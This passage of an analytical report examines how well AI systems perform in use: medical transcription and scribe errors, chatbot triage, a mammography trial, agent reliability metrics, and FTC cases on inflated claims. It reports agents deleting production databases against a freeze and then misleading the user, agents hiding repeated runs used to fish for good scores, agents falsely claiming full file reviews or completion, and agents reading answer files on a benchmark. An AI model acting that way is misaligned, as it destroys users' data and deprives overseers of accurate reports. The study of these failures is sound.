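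The objection is weaker if the alert replaces existing care. If nurses screen patients less often because they rely on the alert, the cases it misses become more dangerous. MetroHealth's trial added the alert to standard care, so its results don't support cutting back on screening.

### Invented text in medical notes

Transcription software can introduce errors into a patient's record that doctors later rely on. OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model, in 2022. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran it on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, an archive for research on aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke). *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and that 38% of these inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they described violence.

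Long pauses made Whisper more likely to invent text. Researchers usually score speech recognition by comparing a transcript with the words someone spoke, so they learn little from the score about what the software does during silence. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. That figure is not an error rate for medical appointments, and a product can reduce the problem by removing silent stretches before transcription. But a hospital that knew only Whisper's accuracy on speech would have had no reason to expect invented text during silence.

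Many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in mid-2024, in which 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of those drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. A further 9.3% misused something that was actually said, such as by listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

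Most of the errors were minor, but 5.3% of the sampled drafts contained one that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed. Another contained a false statement that the patient had diabetes. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had an error this serious.

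The doctor's review is therefore essential, but it is hard to verify from the outside. Doctors left unchanged 14.9% of the 960 notes for which the supplier provided editing data. They may have read those notes carefully, since 68% of the rated drafts had no problems to correct, but an unedited note looks the same whether or not the doctor checked it. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians likewise considered a scribe safe only if someone examined every note before filing it.

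Reported error rates depend heavily on the unit being counted. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an evaluation of 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes, in which 1.47% were hallucinated and 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or treatment. By the same calculation as for citations in court filings, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination, so the 1.47% rate is not evidence of greater safety than the 11.5% at Davis. A clinic comparing two products needs to know whether each supplier counted sentences or notes.

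In May 2026 Ontario's Auditor General published results for 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for doctors. Evaluators had tested them on simulated appointments. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that nine invented information, such as referrals that had not happened, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Seventeen missed important details about mental health in at least one test. According to CJME, Auditor General Shelley Spence said the province had not evaluated the scribes adequately before doctors started using them.

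These are counts of products that made an error, so they don't show how often a doctor would encounter one. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) adds that the counts apply to tools in use up to summer 2025, and that such tools change quickly. The counts do show that being on an approved list was not evidence that a product's notes were accurate.

Doctors cannot catch some errors in AI-written notes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes staged appointments in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. Two AI scribes copied 11 and 12 of them into their notes. Ten of the mistakes were in translating the patient's words, and one scribe copied eight of these while the other copied all ten. A doctor who needed the interpreter would probably approve such a note, because it matches what the doctor heard.

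Doctors' own notes also contain errors, and omissions are particularly common, according to *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*. Taylor and colleagues did not measure how often the same doctors made mistakes in their own notes, so the pilot cannot establish whether the scribe made records better or worse.

### Good answers that patients could not use

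In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help patients who consult them at home, where no doctor reviews the exchange. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

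When the models were given the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right response in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

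Much of the loss happened before the model gave its advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, but the models often did not get enough information to give a correct answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of all the conversations.

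At least about half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition did not include one in their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which only 34% were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

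The scoring may exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. This favours longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. They were also imagining the symptoms rather than feeling them. The data date from August to October 2024, so the models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, but a higher score on medical knowledge would not show that they do.

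Testing the models on artificial patients would not have revealed the problem either. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its results did not predict which scenarios real people found difficult. A health service has to test a chatbot with real patients to find out how well they will do with it.

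### What the Swedish mammography trial justifies

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that measured how well doctors screen for breast cancer with an AI system. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, the system sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read those with lower risk and two read those with high risk.

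Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the control group. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the additional detections did not bring more false alarms. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which the AI group required 44% less reading by radiologists.

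The researchers followed the women for two years to find cancers that screening had missed. They counted 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. But the data don't show that AI "reduces" these cancers by 12%, as ecancer reported.

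Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group (338 against 262), but only 11 fewer appeared in that group over the following two years (82 against 93). Some of the additional cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would not have caused symptoms for years, if ever. Finding them early could save lives or lead to unnecessary treatment, and two years is too short to tell which.

Even so, a screening programme has much better grounds for relying on this result than Michigan had for relying on Epic's AUC. The trial measured how radiologists and the software performed together in normal working conditions, and compared this with existing care. It also looked for the cancers that both had missed. A high score for the software alone could not have shown whether radiologists would ignore its warnings or trust it too much.

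Mammography may also vary less from place to place than sepsis care, because a mammogram is a fairly standard image, while a sepsis score depends on when staff take blood and what they record. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that another AI system maintained its performance at five screening services with different patients and practices.

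The Swedish evidence is still limited to a particular set-up. The trial used one type of mammography machine and one AI product, which Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies as Transpara version 1.7.0. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so a clinic with newly trained staff could get different results. Every mammogram was read by at least one radiologist, and Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing radiologists with AI. A programme that let the software clear low-risk mammograms alone would need a new trial.

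## Why can a system that passes its tests fail in use?

The Swedish trial tested radiologists and software together on the job they would later do. Evidence is usually weaker for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or changing records. Rabanser and colleagues note that developers typically run an agent once through a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, and report the average score. An agent can score well on such a test and still do serious damage in use.

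### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want to an AI agent. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that he worked with the agent for nine days on a database of business contacts, then told it to "freeze" the code. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database during the freeze.

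The agent's messages then misled Lemkin. According to SFist (2025), the agent produced fake reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible. Replit did recover the data, and The Stack points out that the company's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. The agent also called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and attributed it to panic. This explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

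The model could take Lemkin's written instruction into account, but no technical control enforced it. He could not tell from nine days of useful work whether the agent would obey a freeze every time.

A similar failure hit PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies, on 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the company's founder, says that its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and its backups with a single command to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. The AI Incident Database (2026) quotes him as saying that it took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway eventually helped bring about what the Incident Database entry calls a happy ending.

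TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains how a problem in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, reached the live system. The agent had access to a token, a kind of password for software, whose permissions covered both. Railway's interface deleted data without asking for confirmation, and Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. Crane blamed these arrangements more than the model. They made the failure severe, but the agent still had to issue the command. Neither case shows how often agents do that.

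### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose two agents each average 90% on the same tasks. One is erratic and has a 90% chance of success on every task. The other is predictable and always succeeds on the same nine tasks in ten and always fails on the rest. A developer has to run each task more than once to tell them apart.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference as outcome consistency. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half the runs succeed. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 and the predictable agent scores 1. The 0.64 assumes many runs per task. With only five, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average, because it would happen to succeed on all five runs of many tasks.

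Two other measures also use repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) credits pass^k to Yao and colleagues, who created the benchmark τ-bench. If runs are independent, a task with success rate p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k and a pass^k of p^k.

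| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |
| At least one success in five runs | 99.999% | 90% |
| Five successes in five runs | 59% | 90% |

The erratic agent looks better if one success is enough, as when a programmer generates five versions and keeps the one that works, but much worse if every run must succeed, as in customer service.

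An integrator can work around only the predictable agent's failures. A test can show which requests to give to staff, as with the refund system that failed only on gift-card orders. The erratic agent's failures in a test don't predict where it will fail next, so if the integrator removes the kinds of request on which it failed, it will still fail on 10% of the rest.

If the integrator runs the erratic agent three times on each request and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, provided that the runs fail independently. Repetition doesn't help with the predictable agent, which would give the same wrong answer each time. It also works only when the integrator can compare the outputs before acting on them. In the PocketOS case, the database was gone before anyone could have run the agent again.

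### Four parts of reliability

Consistency is one of four dimensions in Rabanser and colleagues' framework, along with robustness, predictability and safety. Their consistency score includes whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and take similar amounts of time and money. An agent that uses 1,000 units of text on one run and 50,000 on an identical one may get the right answer both times and still be impossible to budget for.

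Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The researchers divide accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy and cap the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when they reword its instructions scores 0.75. The ratio does not reflect how high normal accuracy is, so an agent that gets 20% both times scores 1.

Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence is a useful guide to its success. It has two parts:

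- Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. The researchers group tasks by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, average the gaps according to group size, and subtract the result from 1.
- Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The researchers measure it as an AUC, as in the sepsis studies: the chance that a success had higher confidence than a failure.

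An agent can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. If the erratic agent states 90% confidence on every task, its calibration is perfect but its discrimination is no better than chance. A clerk with time to review only 100 of its 1,000 answers would not know which to pick. If the agent's confidence dropped on the runs that were going wrong, the clerk could catch the failures even though they follow no pattern across tasks.

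The researchers combine the two parts in a Brier score, which is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The erratic agent would score 0.91 by stating 90% every time, so a high score does not show that an agent's stated confidence helps to find its errors.

They calculate safety by multiplying the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.25, scores 0.995. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and they report safety separately.

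### How 15 models performed

The researchers applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. From τ-bench, the researchers used 26 airline tasks, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds.

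Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task, injected faults, such as failed database calls, with a 20% probability, and changed details such as field names and date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another AI model judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious the violations were.

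Recent models were generally better calibrated and broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Most models coped well with injected faults and changes of format, but less well with reworded instructions, particularly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds, which matters for anyone planning to automate refunds.

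Consistency had improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The gains on τ-bench started from a low base. When the researchers kept only the answers with the highest stated confidence, most models did no better than with a random selection of answers. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

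Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' public dashboard, shows how an overall score can hide this weakness. The most accurate agent succeeded 80.0% of the time and had an overall reliability of 0.85, but its discrimination was 0.54, barely better than chance. Poor discrimination affects the overall score only indirectly, through the Brier score.

The researchers' main conclusion is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. The comparison is not straightforward, because the two scales leave different amounts of room for improvement. Accuracy on the dashboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, because it fails so regularly, and a score that starts that high cannot rise as fast as accuracy. The findings on particular measures, such as the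 lack of progress in discrimination on GAIA, are firmer than the overall comparison.

Measures of reliability can also be flawed. An earlier version of the study used a formula that scored consistency as zero for any task with mixed results, even four successes in five attempts. Four readers independently reported the error, and the researchers corrected it.

They acknowledge other limits. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and they ran each with only one set of supporting software. They relied on an AI model to judge safety. They also turned off the models' built-in randomness where possible, so agents may be less consistent at ordinary settings. They argue that tests like theirs, such as rewording the order not to delete the database, could have exposed the weakness in Replit's agent before release. This is plausible, but they did not test Replit's agent.

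### What newer models show

Later results still show a large gap between what a model can do once and what it does every time. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran coding agents five times on expert-written tasks for unfamiliar software projects, and counted the tasks on which each model earned full marks.

| Model | Full marks at least once | Full marks on all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 tasks | 9 tasks |
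| GPT-6 Astra | 36 tasks | 15 tasks |

Opus 5.5 is therefore the better choice for someone who can run it several times and check the results, and Astra is better for someone who needs the first attempt to be right. But of the 36 tasks Astra completed at least once, it succeeded on every attempt at only 15, or 42%, compared with 19% for Opus 5.5.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the most variable scores on individual tasks, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points between runs. Yet its average over the whole benchmark was the most stable, changing by only about 0.4 points from run to run, because good and bad runs on different tasks cancelled out. A provider can therefore get nearly the same score each time it repeats a benchmark and still have an agent that is erratic on any given task, so an integrator has to look at the results task by task.

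### Errors that multiply over steps

A test made of short tasks is a poor guide to how an agent will do on long ones, because a long task gives it more chances to fail. If a task has n steps and each independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would therefore complete about 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks.

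This calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, that steps fail independently, and that one failed step ruins the task. These assumptions often don't hold for real agents. An agent that runs its own code may notice an error and fix it, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies. An early misunderstanding may ruin every later step.

The evidence on constant risk is mixed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) rejected it for all five frontier models it could analyse on one set of tasks, but for only three of five on a newer version. When the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on, it could not reject constant risk for any of the models. The formula helps show why task length matters, but it is not useful for predicting a particular agent's success rate.

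The same arithmetic applies to the time horizon, a widely quoted measure of AI progress published by the evaluation group METR. It measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the usual figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives a horizon of about five working hours for the best model in a 2026 update. A manager who takes this to mean that the model can reliably do five-hour jobs should expect half of them to fail. Under constant risk, the model would reach 90% success only on tasks of about 46 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about four minutes. Newer models have longer horizons, but under the same assumption the ratios between these task lengths do not change.

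### Tests that differ from the work

A system can pass a benchmark with fixed conditions and then fail when conditions change at work. For example, a company may move its database, a supplier may change its data format, or customers may phrase the same request in ways no tester thought of. Rabanser and colleagues suggest building benchmarks that can vary these details automatically and repeating the tests over time.

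Test tasks can also be unrepresentative. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often include only work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, instead tested AI models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather context and use tools as its staff do. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of these newer models nor any of the four others tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the October test had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation, so other employers could get quite different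 results.

AI companies get uneven results from AI in their own work. According to internal OpenAI figures reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a trained model). An average success rate across all this work would be misleading for any one part of it.

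*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with 80% success. The lengths projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from differences in how each source defined tasks and success, so it does not show exactly how much benchmarks exaggerate. But the gap is far too large for a buyer to treat the benchmark figure as a forecast.

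An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. While revising their study, the Princeton researchers found three ways for agents to reach GAIA's answers. Each task's folder, which the agent could open, held a file with the correct answer. The paths to some attachments revealed the benchmark's name. Copies of the answers were also online, and in many cases agents went straight to them. The researchers closed all three routes. An agent handling customers' refund requests has no answer file to open, so marks earned that way would not measure how well it handles them.

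### Tests that mark answers wrongly

Some benchmarks contain wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks from τ-bench because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of the original 50, such as incorrect answer keys and ambiguous instructions. If correct work were marked wrong on all 24, a perfect agent would score 52%. The errors could also let an agent pass a task by doing the wrong thing.

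When the Princeton researchers removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, accuracy rose significantly and calibration improved. An agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The faulty tasks had made agents look worse than they were, so poor tests do not always overstate a system's ability. Other benchmarks have flaws too. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

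Even a benchmark with correct answers can encourage a model to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give one mark for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 marks on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Training or selecting a model for high scores therefore favours guessing whenever the model doesn't know the answer.

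Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 test questions correctly without guessing. One leaves the other 30 unanswered and scores 70. The other guesses, gets six of them right and scores 76. The model that guesses ranks higher, but if the questions were refund requests, it would send out 24 wrong decisions, while the other model would refer 30 requests to staff.

Kalai and colleagues suggest penalising wrong answers and telling the model what the penalty is. A penalty of t/(1 − t) makes it best for the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three marks, so the guesser in the example would score 76 − 72 = 4, against 70 for the cautious model. This works only if the model can identify which answers it is unsure of, and the weak discrimination on GAIA suggests that many agents still do this poorly.

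### When agents report on their own work

An integrator that cannot check every result may rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Several 2026 studies suggest that this is a mistake.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper it had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

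Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. In its own record, Fable 5 described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye do not decide whether this was cheating or confusion. Either way, staff had to check all the results themselves, which removed much of the benefit of using an agent.

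That experiment involved one research problem and two models. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on more ordinary work. They asked agents to review sets of files and state what the review had covered. One task, for example, was to find security problems in a billing service. All the files fitted within the models' working memory, and the instructions did not encourage lying. The researchers then compared each agent's report with the log of the files it had opened.

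In 67.9% of 1,140 file-review runs, the AI agent did not open every file, even under a lenient standard that counted a file as opened if the agent had seen one distinctive line of it. Of these incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report. Most of these reports claimed a full review, and the rest did not mention the gap. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything, so the false claims hid real problems. An AI model judged what each report claimed. All five scenarios were file reviews, so the rates may not hold for other kinds of work.

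Errors in agents' reports on their own work tend to favour the agent. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the inaccurate claims it examined overstated success. One agent's work passed 225 tests and the agent reported "Done", but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so they never reached the request they were meant to update. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested agents on building other agents, all nine reports that the evidence did not support claimed completion. The evidence contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

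These numbers are small, but they suggest that an integrator can usually believe an agent that reports a failure, and should check one that reports success. The check has to look at the result itself, such as by looking for a refund in the payment records rather than asking the agent whether it sent the money. Similarly, Lemkin could have tried the rollback regardless of what the agent said about recovery.

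Training may encourage these overstatements for much the same reason it encourages guessing. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, can make models more sensitive to what a grader seems likely to reward. If the grader cannot tell that the model left a file unread, a report that hides the omission gets the same reward as a complete review and takes less work.

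### Will better models remove the problem?

Perhaps a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable, so reliability needs no separate attention. There is some mathematical support for this, since a high average score limits how inconsistent an agent can be, and an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent. At a given average score, outcome consistency is lowest when every task has the same success rate, as with the erratic agent. This minimum is 0.64 at an average score of 90% and 0.96 at 99%. At 99%, the average chance of five successes in five runs is also at least 95%.

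Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a perfect agent but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. While agents remain imperfect, two with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how safely a company can use them.

Their point about harder benchmarks is less convincing for an integrator. A marketplace's refund requests do not get harder because researchers have written a new test, so a better model might become dependable enough for that job. But the accuracy required also depends on how the marketplace then uses the model. At 99.9% accuracy, an agent handling 1,000 requests a day makes about one error a day, which may be acceptable if the refunds are small. If managers respond to the good results by removing the clerk and letting the agent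 approve refunds of £4,000, the same error rate could cost more than before.

Capability is rising fast. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of tasks leading models could complete had been doubling every four months. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Because this result measures repeated success rather than a single win, it suggests that models can become much more dependable on a fixed task within months.

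AI models' results are weaker where success is harder to define. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers, but it is harder to apply to choices such as which research question to pursue.

So the objection is most plausible for work that software can check, where an integrator can also catch many of the remaining failures automatically. Even there, the check has to cover what matters. The coding agent's work passed 225 tests, but none of them checked whether the changes had reached the right place. Models have improved less at work that depends on judgment, and a person may need to redo much of the task to find out whether the agent did it properly.

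## How are capability claims made, and why do they inflate?

Few buyers can test an AI system hundreds of times on their own work before paying for it, so they rely on the seller's claims. A capability claim is any statement, name, figure or demonstration used to convey what a system can do. Even a claim based on a genuine test can mislead if the seller reports the result without the test conditions.

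### Six forms of claim

A product's name is the shortest capability claim, and it is too short to include conditions. DoNotPay, a subscription service for consumer and legal disputes, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". That phrase is central to *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising. DoNotPay's chief executive promised California's bar regulator in January 2022 that the company would drop the phrase, but the company was still using it in November 2023. As with Tesla's "Autopilot", a customer cannot tell from the name which tasks the product handles or how often it fails.

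A demonstration leaves out how many attempts were made and who chose the task. Suppose a system can book an appointment by phone 30% of the time. A seller who records ten calls has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of recording at least one success, and a buyer who hears only that call has no way of knowing about the others. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that Air AI, which sold software for holding phone conversations with customers, emailed people links to "demos" that supposedly showed "over $383,000 in sales in a single day".

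A benchmark score covers tasks that someone else chose, and developers often report it from a single run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a 2025 result of 72.6% on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. An office manager can't tell from that number which tasks failed, whether the same ones fail each time, or whether a failure leaves a file unopened or deletes it.

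An accuracy percentage describes how well a product does its own job, but it can leave out what counted as an error, how serious the errors were and how much people helped the system. Presto Automation, which sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants, advertised "over 94% accuracy even in noisy environments". A restaurant can't tell from this whether the other orders were missing a napkin or contained an ingredient the customer was allergic to.

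Testimonials can inflate capability claims by leaving out unsuccessful customers or misstating where the praise came from. Air AI's emails linked to testimonials such as "$0-$300k in first month!", with no count of the buyers who earned nothing. DoNotPay's website attributed praise to the Los Angeles Times, but according to the FTC, the words came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where the newspaper hosts young people's writing.

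An executive's forecast about a system that doesn't exist yet may lead customers to expect more from the product they are buying today. DoNotPay's chief executive, for example, said the company aimed "to replace the $200-billion-dollar legal industry with artificial intelligence". Nobody can test that statement against the current product, because it contains no date, task or error rate.

### From a student thesis to a sales page

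Workado, formerly Content at Scale, sold a tool that classified texts as written by a person or by AI. The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* is detailed enough to trace the tool's accuracy claim from the original tests to what customers saw on screen.

Students in Norway had developed the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly as "RoBERTa-academic-detector". They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and published the results. The students were the provider, and Workado, which built their model into its own product, was the integrator.

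| Stage | What the reader saw | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Students' published results | 98.3% accuracy on academic text, and at best 74.5% on other text | Nothing that matters here |
| Workado's website, October 2023 | 98.3% accuracy on "your content", including text from ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and GPT-4 | The limit to academic text, the lower results, and the fact that the AI-written training text all came from ChatGPT |
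| Workado's website, April 2024 | "98% accuracy rate", with a warning that AI-detected writing can affect grades and search rankings | The same qualifications |
| The tool's result | A sentence highlighted in red because it "reads very robotic" | Any error rate |

Workado's website left out almost all the qualifications in the students' results. Workado dropped "academic" from the name and used the highest figure for every kind of text. It also told customers that the tool was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries, which would have reassured the marketers it was selling to. The FTC alleges that this was untrue and that Workado ran no tests of its own on such text. Workado also presented false alarms as a strength, writing that the tool was "so good, it will even flag human-written text as AI".

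The FTC also dropped a qualification when it summarised the case in an April 2025 press release, which put the tool's accuracy on general text at 53%. But the complaint gives 53.2% as only the share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model detected. The model's best overall accuracy on non-academic text was the 74.5% in the table.

If the 74.5% and 53.2% figures came from the same test, and half the test texts were human-written, the model correctly recognised about 95.8% of the human writing (2 × 74.5 − 53.2). It would then miss nearly half of AI-written text but wrongly flag only about 4% of human writing. An editor who used it to check 1,000 human-written articles would still wrongly suspect about 42 of them.

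### Claims with little testing behind them

Workado had a test result, though for the wrong kind of text. According to the FTC, DoNotPay's employees had not tested the quality and accuracy of most of its legal features, and the company had not hired lawyers to do so. A customer who wanted to sue for assault had to describe the incident in a short phrase. The chatbot then asked for any further questions or concerns, gave the same irrelevant reply whatever the customer typed, and produced a half-page demand letter. DoNotPay also advertised that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but the FTC says it could not do this.

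Air AI claimed that its software could do "the entire job of a full time agent" and "requires zero management". The FTC alleges that the software often failed to place calls, schedule appointments, take down email addresses or answer questions accurately. One buyer spent months preparing it for a building company, where it would answer questions about house plans. It hung up on people moments after they answered, read aloud parts of the script it was not meant to say, and made up answers to questions he had not scripted. He decided he could not show it to the building company.

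Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used it and that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%. Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* reports that the company also advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, which is the same number.

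Demonstrating an error rate that low takes a very large test. If reviewers find no severe errors in n summaries, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support a rate below one in 100,000, they would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. This assumes the rate is per summary. If Pieces was counting sentences or individual facts, the advertised rate would allow far more errors per patient.

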